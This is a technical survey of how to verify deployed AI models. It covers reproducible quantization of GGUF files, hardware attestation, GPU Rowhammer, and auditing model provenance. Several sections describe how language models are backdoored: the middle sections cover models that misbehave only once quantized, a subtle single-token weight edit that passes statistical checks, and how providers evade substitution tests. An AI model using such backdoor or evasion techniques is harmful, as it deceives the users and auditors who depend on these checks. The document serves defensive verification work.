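A developer's signature covers only the full-precision weights, which usually take 16 bits each. Many people run a quantized copy that someone else made. The quantizer can sign that copy too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a tampered copy. The quantizer's signature shows who made the copy, but not whether it came from the developer's weights. To establish that, someone has to quantize the signed weights again and compare the bytes, a check known as re-derivation.

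The name on a download page may not identify who made the quantized copy. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found that a quantized Phi-3.5 file in Ollama's official library was byte-identical to two Hugging Face uploads under unrelated names. A third upload had the same weights but different metadata.

Some developers quantize their own models, so customers still have to trust the conversion, but they only have to trust the developer, not a third party. IBM's *gguf*, a public set of build scripts, converts Granite models to GGUF, tests that they run and publishes them under IBM's account. It also lists the llama.cpp build that worked for each model, such as b9850 for Granite 4.2.

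### Quantizing a block of weights

GGUF quantization divides weights into small blocks. It stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, and stores one scale for the whole block. The runtime multiplies the code by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

Suppose a block has four weights and the codes run from −8 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. With a scale of 0.102, the block becomes:

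| Original weight | Weight divided by 0.102 | Code | Value the runtime uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.18 | 1 | 0.102 |
| −0.31 | −3.04 | −3 | −0.306 |
| 0.44 | 4.31 | 4 | 0.408 |
| 0.70 | 6.86 | 7 | 0.714 |

The squared errors add up to about 0.0016. A scale of 0.100 would give the same four codes but a total error of 0.0021, so 0.102 is the better choice.

The most widely used GGUF types, called k-quants, are more complex. According to *Mind the Gap*, they group weights into superblocks of 256. A 4-bit superblock has eight blocks of 32 weights, and each block has its own scale and offset. The program also quantizes these scales and offsets. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

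Five inputs determine the bytes of the finished file:

- The full-precision weights.
- The recipe, which gives the number format for each tensor. A name such as Q4_K_M stands for a mix of formats, with most tensors at 4 bits and some at more.
- The calibration data, if the quantizer uses any. In llama.cpp this is an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. It tells the program which weights need the most accuracy.
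- The tokenizer, chat template and metadata, which GGUF stores in the same file.
- The build environment, meaning the llama.cpp release, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings.

### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one representative file from each repository, and none of the 198 files came with a record of everything needed to re-derive it.

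The sources were much easier to find. In 148 repositories (75%), a verifier could obtain both the full-precision weights and any importance matrix, so only the record of the build environment was missing. This count is generous because it accepts public weights for the base model a repository names, even if the quantized model is a fine-tuned version of it. The count falls to 111 if the repository must include a full-precision GGUF file.

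The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write by hand. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting used for quantization. Publishers don't record enough for someone else to repeat their work reliably, but the files may still be reproducible, since a verifier can guess the environment and check whether the bytes match.

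### Rebuilding the published files

Liu and Tsai tried this on four of the repositories, all from bartowski, a Hugging Face publisher who discloses more than most. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3.5. Each repository had a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0), so there were eight files to reproduce. The researchers used the publisher's own full-precision file and importance matrix and compared the weights tensor by tensor.

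| What the verifier used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the model card disclosed | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The card and the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The card, the exact recipe and the right floating-point setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The label "Q4_K_M" didn't fully describe the publisher's recipe. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had stored some tensors at full 32-bit precision and others at 5, 6 or 8 bits, where llama.cpp's standard recipe uses other formats. The researchers copied the recipe from the published file, which lists the format of every tensor. They then repeated the test with all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model. None matched using the model card alone, but all 23 matched on x86 with the recipe.

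A verifier can take the recipe from the file under test because the recipe is only a list of format labels, and a dishonest quantizer can't hide altered weights in it. The quantizer could still choose a recipe that makes the model worse.

The file that failed on x86 was the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B, made with an older llama.cpp release. That release compiles its quantization code for the processor of the machine it is built on. The researchers tried six configurations, and at best 170 of 339 tensors matched. The file was probably made in an environment they didn't try, but a verifier can't rule out tampering from this result.

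On arm64, two of the 8-bit files also failed, each because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros. The two processor types store different codes for these blocks, but the codes represent the same numbers, so the models would behave identically even though their hashes would differ.

These tests began with bartowski's full-precision file, not the developer's released weights. For one other repository, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu and Tsai also repeated the earlier conversion from the developer's release, and the result matched the publisher's full-precision file exactly. With a newer version of the converter, the weights still matched but the metadata didn't. A complete check from signed weights to quantized copy needs to cover both conversion and quantization, and the quantized file for this model never matched.

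The trial is small, and even an additional test on an IBM Granite model used a copy made by bartowski. Patodiya reproduced nine files from Ollama's library, which gives some independent support. All nine matched in every tensor, although Patodiya had to restore an older llama.cpp recipe for one of them.

### An exact match can be a broken model

Five of the nine files that Patodiya matched to the developers' weights hardly worked. Patodiya had tested 305 files from Ollama's library, and these five were among the seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. The five had been quantized to very few bits without calibration data. When Patodiya quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B again with an importance matrix, its score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four failing sizes.

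An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that Ollama's conversions were defective. It had compared them with another publisher's copies, which worked but were made with a different recipe that used calibration data. A verifier who doesn't know the recipe can make the same mistake in a security investigation and accuse an honest publisher of tampering.

### Why two honest computers produce different bytes

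Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can multiply and add in one fused operation and round once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds it to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0029.

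Compilers choose between these methods when they build a program. In the llama.cpp release that Liu and Tsai studied most closely, the default arm64 build fused the operations and the default x86 build didn't. This small difference can lead the two builds to different results when they search for the best scale. In the example block above, a weight of 0.459 would lie exactly halfway between codes 4 and 5. It would get code 5 with a scale of 0.1019 but code 4 with a scale of 0.1021.

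Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights into four formats on both types of computer. The default builds gave different results for three of the four. When they compiled both with the option `-ffp-contract=off`, which prevents the fused operation, all four matched. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for reproducible quantization, had already identified the cause and in July 2026 proposed making this setting standard in llama.cpp. The proposal was still open in September.

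The setting has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it, a 0.06% increase that could be chance. This result comes from one small model and one format, but the setting changes only how a few near-ties round, so a large loss elsewhere would be surprising.

The fix may not extend to GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantization methods that run on GPUs. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp on ordinary processors. If the GPU methods can't produce the same bytes each time, a verifier may have to rely on hardware that attests to the conversion.

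### The calibration data has to come with the model

Publishing the calibration text isn't enough to let others reproduce a quantized model exactly. Liu and Tsai downloaded the text that one model card linked to, confirmed its hash and recomputed the importance matrix with the stated llama.cpp release. None of the matrix's 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

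The publisher therefore has to supply the matrix, and a signed manifest should include its hash. The hash identifies which matrix the quantizer used but doesn't show that the matrix was harmless. A dishonest quantizer could choose a matrix that steers the rounding the way they want, and re-derivation would reproduce the result.

Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results to a transparency log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. Debian, a Linux distribution, already checks its software by rebuilding it, and over 96% of the packages in one release come out byte-for-byte identical. New quantized files could probably be reproduced at a similar rate if llama.cpp adopted the compiler setting and publishers recorded their recipes.

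Until then, an owner with enough disk space can download the signed weights, verify them and quantize them locally. For a model with 7 billion weights, the download is about 14 GB instead of roughly 4 GB. The owner then has to trust their own copy of the quantization program instead of someone else's conversion.

That program is a realistic target. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a tampered quantizer can plant a hidden trigger just by changing which way some weights round. In one image classifier, the trigger worked every time, while accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.8%. Re-derivation would expose such a file if the rebuilder had a clean copy of the program, but not if both parties had installed the same tampered release, because their files would match.

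### Accepting files that almost match

A verifier who can't reproduce the build environment might compare the files statistically and accept small differences. Liu and Tsai tested whether this would be safe. Between two honest builds of a 4-bit model, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step usually moves the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, so random tampering looks different from rounding noise.

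It is difficult to decide how much noise to allow. Across several pairs of honest environments, up to 0.19% of the weights moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to tolerate that much, which leaves room for about two million one-step changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers that represent a single token in a model's vocabulary, keeping every change below the detection threshold. Given the words "the opposite of hot is", the altered model continued with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts. The altered model passed all their statistical tests, but an exact comparison would have detected the changes.

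### Checking only some of the blocks

Another shortcut is to re-derive a random sample of a model's blocks. Suppose a file has N units and an attacker has altered m of them. One random check misses the altered units with probability 1 − m/N. If the verifier makes k independent checks, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 10 of 10,000 units are altered, each check has a 0.999 chance of missing them. A verifier therefore needs 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. The formula allows the verifier to pick the same unit twice. Without repeats, 2,588 checks are enough, which is still more than a quarter of the file.

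Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If the attacker altered 100 of the 10,000 units, 299 checks would be enough for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If they altered only one, the verifier would have to check 9,500 different units for the same chance. The attack on a single token is closer to the second case, because the numbers for one token in that model fill only six superblocks. A verifier would have to check about 39% of the model for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

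Checking only a sample of blocks doesn't save much work in practice. To recompute a block, the verifier needs the matching full-precision weights and has to know that they are genuine. An ordinary hash covers the whole source file, so the verifier has to download all of it before checking any block, and might as well quantize the whole model. Sampling also requires a quantizer build that reproduces blocks exactly, since otherwise a correctly quantized block can fail the check.

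### Models that turn harmful when quantized

Re-derivation can't detect an attack hidden in the full-precision weights. In the example block, any weight between 0.357 and 0.459 gets the code 4, so many different sets of weights produce the same quantized model. *Mind the Gap* exploits this by first training a model to misbehave, then adjusting its weights, mostly within ranges likely to leave the codes unchanged, until the full-precision version behaves well. A third party who quantizes those weights produces the harmful model without knowing it.

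In one test, the original Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detectable security flaws 71.5% of the time. The attacked model did so 99.9% of the time at full precision, but only 20% after quantization to Q4_K_M. Someone who compared the two models at full precision would have preferred the attacked one. The attacked model's signature would be valid, and re-deriving the quantized file from the signed weights would give an exact match.

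The attacker has to control the source weights, so the risk is greater with an unknown publisher's fine-tuned model than with a well-known developer's original release. The attack may also take some skill. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a smaller model and didn't get a working attack, though they describe the run as preliminary.

Statistical tests on the source weights may not detect such an attack. In *AGENTQ* (2026), the tested weight statistics after a similar attack on models used as agents matched the clean model's to three or four significant figures.

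Testing the quantized file that will run is more reliable. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) shows why, using English-to-Ukrainian translation models. In its tests, the attacked models never confused friendly and enemy forces at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The test messages were synthetic, so the rate might differ in real use. How well the attack worked also depended on the quantization method, so testing one quantized version doesn't show that the others are safe.

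An owner can also try to disrupt the hidden behavior without knowing what it is. One method is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. *Mind the Gap* found that this works, but the right amount of noise differs between models. In one test in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), an attacked model complied with 88% of harmful requests after quantization. One level of noise cut this to 0.2%, but a level ten times lower left it at 33%. An owner who doesn't know what the attack does has no obvious way to tell which level is enough.

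Noise also conflicts with re-derivation, because the resulting file no longer matches the published one. Seo and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem by leaving the quantized weights alone and adding a small correction that restores part of the full-precision model's computation. In the same test, a version that used about 3% more memory reduced compliance to 2.4%. An owner could in principle verify the quantized file first and then add the correction. But the correction relies on the full-precision model behaving well, so it can't help if those weights are harmful too.

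## Proving which model and firmware are running

Verifying a model file does not prove that the chip runs that file. Another program can change the weights after the check but before the chip uses them, and a company that hosts the model may have loaded a different one. Checks on the running system reduce both risks, but the strongest checks need hardware features that ordinary laptops seem to lack.

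### Changes after the check

A startup script can hash a weights file, get the expected value and start the runtime, which then opens the file again. If malware replaces the file after the script hashes it but before the runtime opens it, the runtime loads the replacement even though the script worked correctly. This gap can last for weeks if a server hashes each model once and saves the result. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that a saved result can become outdated and that attackers may tamper with it.

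The loading process can also change the weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions Sleepy Pickles, one of the security company's own attacks, which swaps a model's weights during loading. Someone who examined only the weights stored in the file would miss the swap.

The simplest remedy is to read the file into memory once, hash that copy and load the model from the same copy. This requires enough spare memory to hold the whole file. Keeping the file on storage that the runtime's account can't write to also helps, although an administrator can undo that.

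A Linux feature called dm-verity checks data every time a program reads it from disk. It divides a read-only disk image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, stores a 32-byte hash of each block and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree with a single root hash. A program that tries to read an altered block gets an error instead of the data.

The dm-verity hashes add 32 bytes for every 4,096 bytes of data, or about 0.8%. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models on protected servers, measured the same storage overhead on models from 549 MB to 554 GB. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the check. The model then ran at full speed, because dm-verity checks only data read from the disk. For the same reason, it can't detect a change to weights already in the GPU's memory.

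### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of a chip quickly enough, charge can leak from the neighboring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They found eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. When they used such flips against five image-recognition models, a single flip was enough to reduce accuracy by 56% to 80%.

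One bit can do so much damage because the 16-bit format these models used stores part of each number as an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550 and far outweighs the others in the calculation.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable part of memory, so the attack is mainly a danger when customers share a GPU. The researchers also had error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. ECC on these GPUs can repair one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes, and NVIDIA recommends it as the main defense. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some users turn it off.

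Two later attacks were more serious. *GPUBreach* (2026) used bit flips to alter the tables that control which memory a GPU program can reach, and gained higher privileges on the host. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to cause far more flips. With ECC off, they measured about 73,000 to 378,000 flips per GB on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, compared with about 16 per GB in the 2025 attack.

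With that many flips, some fall within the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two groups with three flips, which ECC may "correct" to a wrong value without reporting an error. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it.

They also gained full control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. One version of the attack worked only if the host had switched off its IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach. Another, using a triple flip, worked even with the IOMMU on. An attacker with full control could rewrite a model's weights directly, without relying on a lucky flip.

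The attack did not work on any GPU Lin and colleagues tested that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the largest data-center GPUs, or on newer GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000. They reported the attack to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. Owners of affected GPUs should keep ECC on, since it still stops most bit flips, and avoid sharing the GPU with strangers. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, although the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

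### Hashing the weights on the GPU

A bit flip in GPU memory doesn't alter the file on disk, so rechecking the file wouldn't detect it. Hashing the weights in GPU memory would. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, can do this, and can also hash each layer separately, which would show where the change is. It produced identical hashes on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so a publisher and a customer don't need the same hardware to compare hashes.

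Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs proposed a similar system for Intel GPUs. It would hash a model in pieces to handle models larger than the GPU's memory, and would reuse earlier results for unchanged parts. They write that checking a 100 GB model would take seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measurements, and their "Performance Results" section is empty.

The paper's estimate of seconds is plausible, since moving 100 GB takes about three seconds at the 32 GB per second it gives for the connection between the host and the GPU. The claimed delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte can cover only the hashing, because moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds.

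More seriously, the sample code reads the model file to hash it, then reads it again to load the model. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, which is the kind of attack the design is meant to prevent. Anyone who builds on this proposal should load the model from the data that the GPU hashed.

Both systems also depend on the machine being uncompromised. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's computer is secure, but malware with administrator rights could fake the result, and a remote customer couldn't tell. Spoczynski and Melara plan to address this with hardware attestation.

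### How attestation works

Attestation lets a remote user check what a machine has loaded without trusting the machine's software. The hardware keeps a record of what it loads and signs the record with a key that the software can't read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe how this works on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs:

1. Each GPU has a secret number fused into the chip.
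2. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The GPU combines the secret with some of the measurements to make a signing key.
4. The user's software, called the verifier, sends the GPU a new random number, or nonce.
5. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with its key.
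6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also follows a chain of five certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that NVIDIA publishes for its official firmware.

The nonce stops an attacker from saving a good report and sending it again after tampering with the machine. The hardware also has to measure each piece of firmware before running it, because malicious firmware that is already running could report a false hash of itself.

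Attestation can also detect a rollback that a signature check allows, because an old firmware release has different measurements from the fixed one. A customer can then refuse to send data to a machine running the old release, even if the GPU would accept that firmware.

### Which chips offer it

NVIDIA introduced this feature with its Hopper generation of data-center GPUs, as part of what it calls confidential computing. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, whose encrypted memory the cloud provider can't read. The processor signs its own report about the software in the virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the customer checks both reports and that the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed.

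*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Hopper's H100 encrypts data on its way to the GPU but doesn't protect the GPU's memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation protects both. Even on Blackwell, the reports don't cover some parts of a large server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers who rent several linked GPUs can't yet verify the program that manages the switch between them, or the switch's routing tables.

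Cloud services also differ in how well they support attestation. The security company CENSUS tested confidential GPUs in several cloud setups, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* concludes that the tools and services around the GPUs need to improve before customers can rely on them consistently.

No consumer NPU appears to offer an equivalent. The public driver code and documentation for AMD's and Intel's laptop NPUs don't describe a signed report of the running firmware. Many laptops have a security chip called a TPM, which can sign a record of the software the computer started. Linux can add the hash of each firmware file a driver loads to that record. This is useful evidence for a company that manages its employees' laptops, but it only shows which file the driver read, not which firmware the NPU is running.

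Many rented GPUs don't offer attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a substitute that identifies a GPU by tiny differences in its timing. The method told individual Blackwell chips apart with 100% accuracy and could also identify the class of GPU a customer was using. A customer could use it to detect a cheaper or different GPU, but it doesn't identify the firmware or the model.

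### Tying the model to the attested software

An attestation report covers what a machine loaded when it started. A server usually loads the model's weights later, so the report would look the same whichever model it ran. The operator can fix this by including the model's hash in something the hardware measures.

Tinfoil uses a free tool called Modelwrap to tie a model's weights to the processor's signed report. Modelwrap downloads the model from Hugging Face at a specific commit, packs it into a read-only disk image and calculates the image's dm-verity root hash. Tinfoil puts that hash in the settings that the operating system receives at startup, and the processor measures those settings and includes the measurement in its report. When the server later loads the weights, dm-verity checks every block against the root hash. The hardware signs the report before the weights are loaded, but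 the report still shows that the server can read only those weights from the image.

For a public model, anyone can download the same commit, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash with the one in the report. Tinfoil also records its code and the hashes of its models in a public transparency log. For a private model, customers can confirm that they are getting the same weights each time, but not what those weights are.

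This answers Tinfoil's main objection to ordinary model signing, which is that whoever controls the server could alter the disk after the signature check. It doesn't protect the weights in GPU memory, which Rowhammer can corrupt. Like a signature, the report helps only customers who check it.

### Apple's public log

Apple uses attestation on a much larger scale in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles iPhone and Mac requests too demanding for the device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple publishes measurements of all PCC software in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that each server's attested measurements match a release in the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

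The log makes it hard for Apple, or someone who has stolen its signing keys, to secretly run special software on a few servers. User devices would refuse to send requests to a server running a release that wasn't in the log, and adding the release to the log would show researchers that it exists. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of its appearance in the log. A release may therefore handle requests for weeks before researchers can examine it, but they can eventually find out what it did.

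Apple protects its model files against tampering the same way it protects its code. But the list of what Apple publishes covers the operating system, applications and other programs and doesn't mention the weights, so outsiders can confirm much more about the software than about the model. Tinfoil's users can identify an open model exactly, but Apple's users can't do this with Apple's own models.

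In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. It also keeps an append-only record of all the hardware, so nobody can secretly add a server. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the rollout was still a preview and Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

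Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check when it launched in 2025. Google had an external auditor review the design and said it planned to add more attestation and transparency later. An audit can cover procedures that attestation doesn't, but it describes the system the auditor saw, while an attestation report describes the server about to receive a request.

### What the customer still has to trust

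*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that attestation can show that the intended software is running, but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors. If an attacker exploits a flaw after startup, the measurements may still match the expected values.

The customer also has to trust the chip maker. Someone who stole the maker's root key could create certificates for fake chips. The GPU's firmware is closed, so a matching measurement shows that it is NVIDIA's official release without revealing what it does. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values, so if it published the hash of a malicious release, every verifier that used its list would accept that release. Apple's use of two vendors reduces this dependence, and public logs make a false reference value easier to discover.

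A cryptographic proof that specific weights produced a specific answer would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but generating one is still far slower than running the model.

### Attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that confidential GPUs rely on. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. From this data they could recover the secret keys that sign attestation reports.

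The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, even though it doesn't break into them. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as explaining that the GPU's attestation depends on the confidential virtual machine on the processor. With a stolen processor key, an attacker can pass NVIDIA's checks while running the GPU's work without protection.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans to release a fix, because its design doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

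These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised, but they leave a large gap. Many customers want attestation because they don't fully trust the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. Customers still need some assurance about the building and the people in it. Apple's hardware record and second vendor help because an attacker would need more than one stolen key.

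Another attack needs only software. On AMD's SEV-SNP processors, the key that signs a report depends on the version of the security firmware, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to produce a report showing a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret used to derive these keys on the first generation of these chips, EPYC Milan. An attacker who has the secret can derive the key for a newer version and sign a false report. Customers who rely on attestation to detect a firmware rollback should avoid this generation.

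### Judging a model by its answers

Most AI providers don't offer attestation, so their customers have only the model's answers to go on. A provider could save money by using a cheaper model for some or all requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares several ways to detect this, along with ways for a provider to avoid detection:

- The customer can ask the model what it is, but the provider can write a system prompt that makes it give any name.
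- The customer can compare its scores on a standard benchmark, but the provider can recognize the questions and use the real model for those.
- The customer can compare the probabilities the model gives to each word with those from a trusted copy. This can reveal small differences, but the provider can refuse to supply the probabilities.
- The customer can compare the text of many answers statistically. This works with any provider, but it is hard to detect a substitute that answers only some of the requests.

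The last method is prone to false alarms because honest providers also use different settings. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or adding a system prompt can make a genuine model's answers look unusual. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish changed settings from partial substitution by using a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. A change in settings shifts the whole batch of answers, while partial substitution should make only some of them stand out.

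Each test uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes of GPU time. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Other tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

These are good results for a test that needs so few resources, but one alarm is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services secretly replace a tenth of their answers, and the test has a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. It would catch about 35 of the 50 but also flag about 66 of the 950 honest services, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. Repeating the test would help, unless an honest service's unusual settings caused the same false alarm each time.

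The test also needs a copy of the advertised model, so customers can't use it on a model whose weights are secret. *API-TAIL* covers substitutes such as older releases, smaller models and models from other families. A quantized copy of the advertised model would probably be harder to detect because its answers differ less from the original's, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass every time.

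## Records and rules an auditor can use

An auditor can rarely watch a publisher build a model or a chipmaker compile its firmware, so the audit depends on their records. A signature on a record shows who made the claims in it. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, advises readers to decide whether they trust the signer before checking the signature, and to trust the signer less if a claim turns out to be false. Someone has to discover the false claim first, so records are most useful when outsiders can test their claims.

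### Build provenance

OpenSSF Model Signing uses the in-toto format to list a model's files and their hashes. In-toto statements can record other claims about the same files. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, defines one such statement for build provenance. The statement records the service that ran the build, the settings the user chose, and inputs such as source code.

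SLSA's build levels describe how hard the record is to forge. At level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious build script can't sign a false record.

An outsider who can't repeat a build has to trust the build service. Outsiders could often repeat the quantization of a model if the publisher recorded every input, but Liu and Tsai found no such record for any of 198 popular GGUF files. Few outsiders have the data or computing power to repeat training, so auditors mostly have to decide whether to trust the claimed provenance of the original weights.

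### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models too. According to Garberding's university seminar slides (2026), CycloneDX has covered models since June 2023, with fields for a model's architecture, training and inference settings, datasets and performance. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for models and datasets.

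The publisher usually writes the bill of materials and can sign it, but neither format requires a signature. An outsider can check the file hashes and repeat a benchmark, but usually can't check whether the list of training datasets is complete. The software list is more useful in practice. When Hugging Face fixed the Transformers flaw in version 5.3.0, a company with an accurate SBOM for each server could have searched the SBOMs for older versions without logging in to every machine.

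### A draft standard for the whole chain

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) objects that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's history without cryptographic verification. This is slightly unfair, since both formats can include hashes, but a hash doesn't show that the history is true. Sharif proposes a chain of five signed records, where each record after the first contains the hash of the previous one.

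| Record | Main claim | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer used this set of documents | Whether one document is in the set, if the developer supplies a proof |
| Weights | These weights came from that training run | The hash, if the weights are public |
| Quantization (optional) | This file came from those weights | The conversion, if all its inputs are public |
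| Deployment | This server runs those weights and signs with this key | A hardware attestation report, if the server provides one |
| Answer | That server gave this answer to this prompt | Whether anyone changed the answer after the server signed it |

The developer or hosting company would hold most of the signing keys, so it would largely be vouching for itself. Checking the signature on the sample training record wouldn't test its claims that all the data is licensed and that a screening found no poisoned documents.

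The draft also leaves gaps that matter for the attacks described earlier. Its weight signature covers only the weights, and its sample deployment record has no field for the chat template, so a server with a malicious template could give wrong answers with valid signatures. The quantization record includes the hash of the conversion program, which is more than most publishers disclose. However, it has no field for the importance matrix, which a verifier may need to reproduce the model.

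The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which accepts drafts from anyone, and is not an internet standard. Version 00 is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, and no later version seems to have replaced it. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), another early draft, defines standard fields for attesting an AI agent's model parameters and the origin of its training data.

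### An audit of one laptop

Suppose an auditor examines a Linux laptop with an Intel NPU. The owner downloaded a model from a publisher that signs its releases, and Intel's open-source runtime compiled it for the NPU. The auditor boots the laptop from their own USB drive before hashing the files, so malware in the installed operating system can't falsify the hashes.

| Item | What the auditor wants to know | Evidence | Who can check |
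|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Did the publisher release them? | Signature and manifest | Anyone |
| Weights | Did the stated training data produce them? | The publisher's records | Not checkable |
| Weights | Are they free of hidden triggers? | Behavior tests, which can miss a rare trigger | Not checkable |
| Chat template | Is it the publisher's, and is it harmless? | Manifest and the template's text | Anyone |
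| Runtime | Is it the official release? | Package signature or hash | Anyone |
| Compiled model | Did it come from the signed weights? | A second compilation | Only with the vendor's help, if the bytes differ |
| Driver | Is it the official release, and what does it do? | Package signature and public source code | Anyone |
| Firmware file | Did Intel release it? | Hash of a copy obtained directly from Intel | Anyone |
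| Firmware file | What does it do? | Source code, which Intel doesn't publish | Only with the vendor's help |
| Firmware in use | Is the NPU running that file? | No public way to get a signed report from the NPU | Not checkable |

The auditor can establish where nearly every file came from without help. Determining what the weights and firmware do is much harder. Intel could let an independent laboratory read the firmware's source code, but the billions of weights have no equivalent document that a laboratory could read to understand them.

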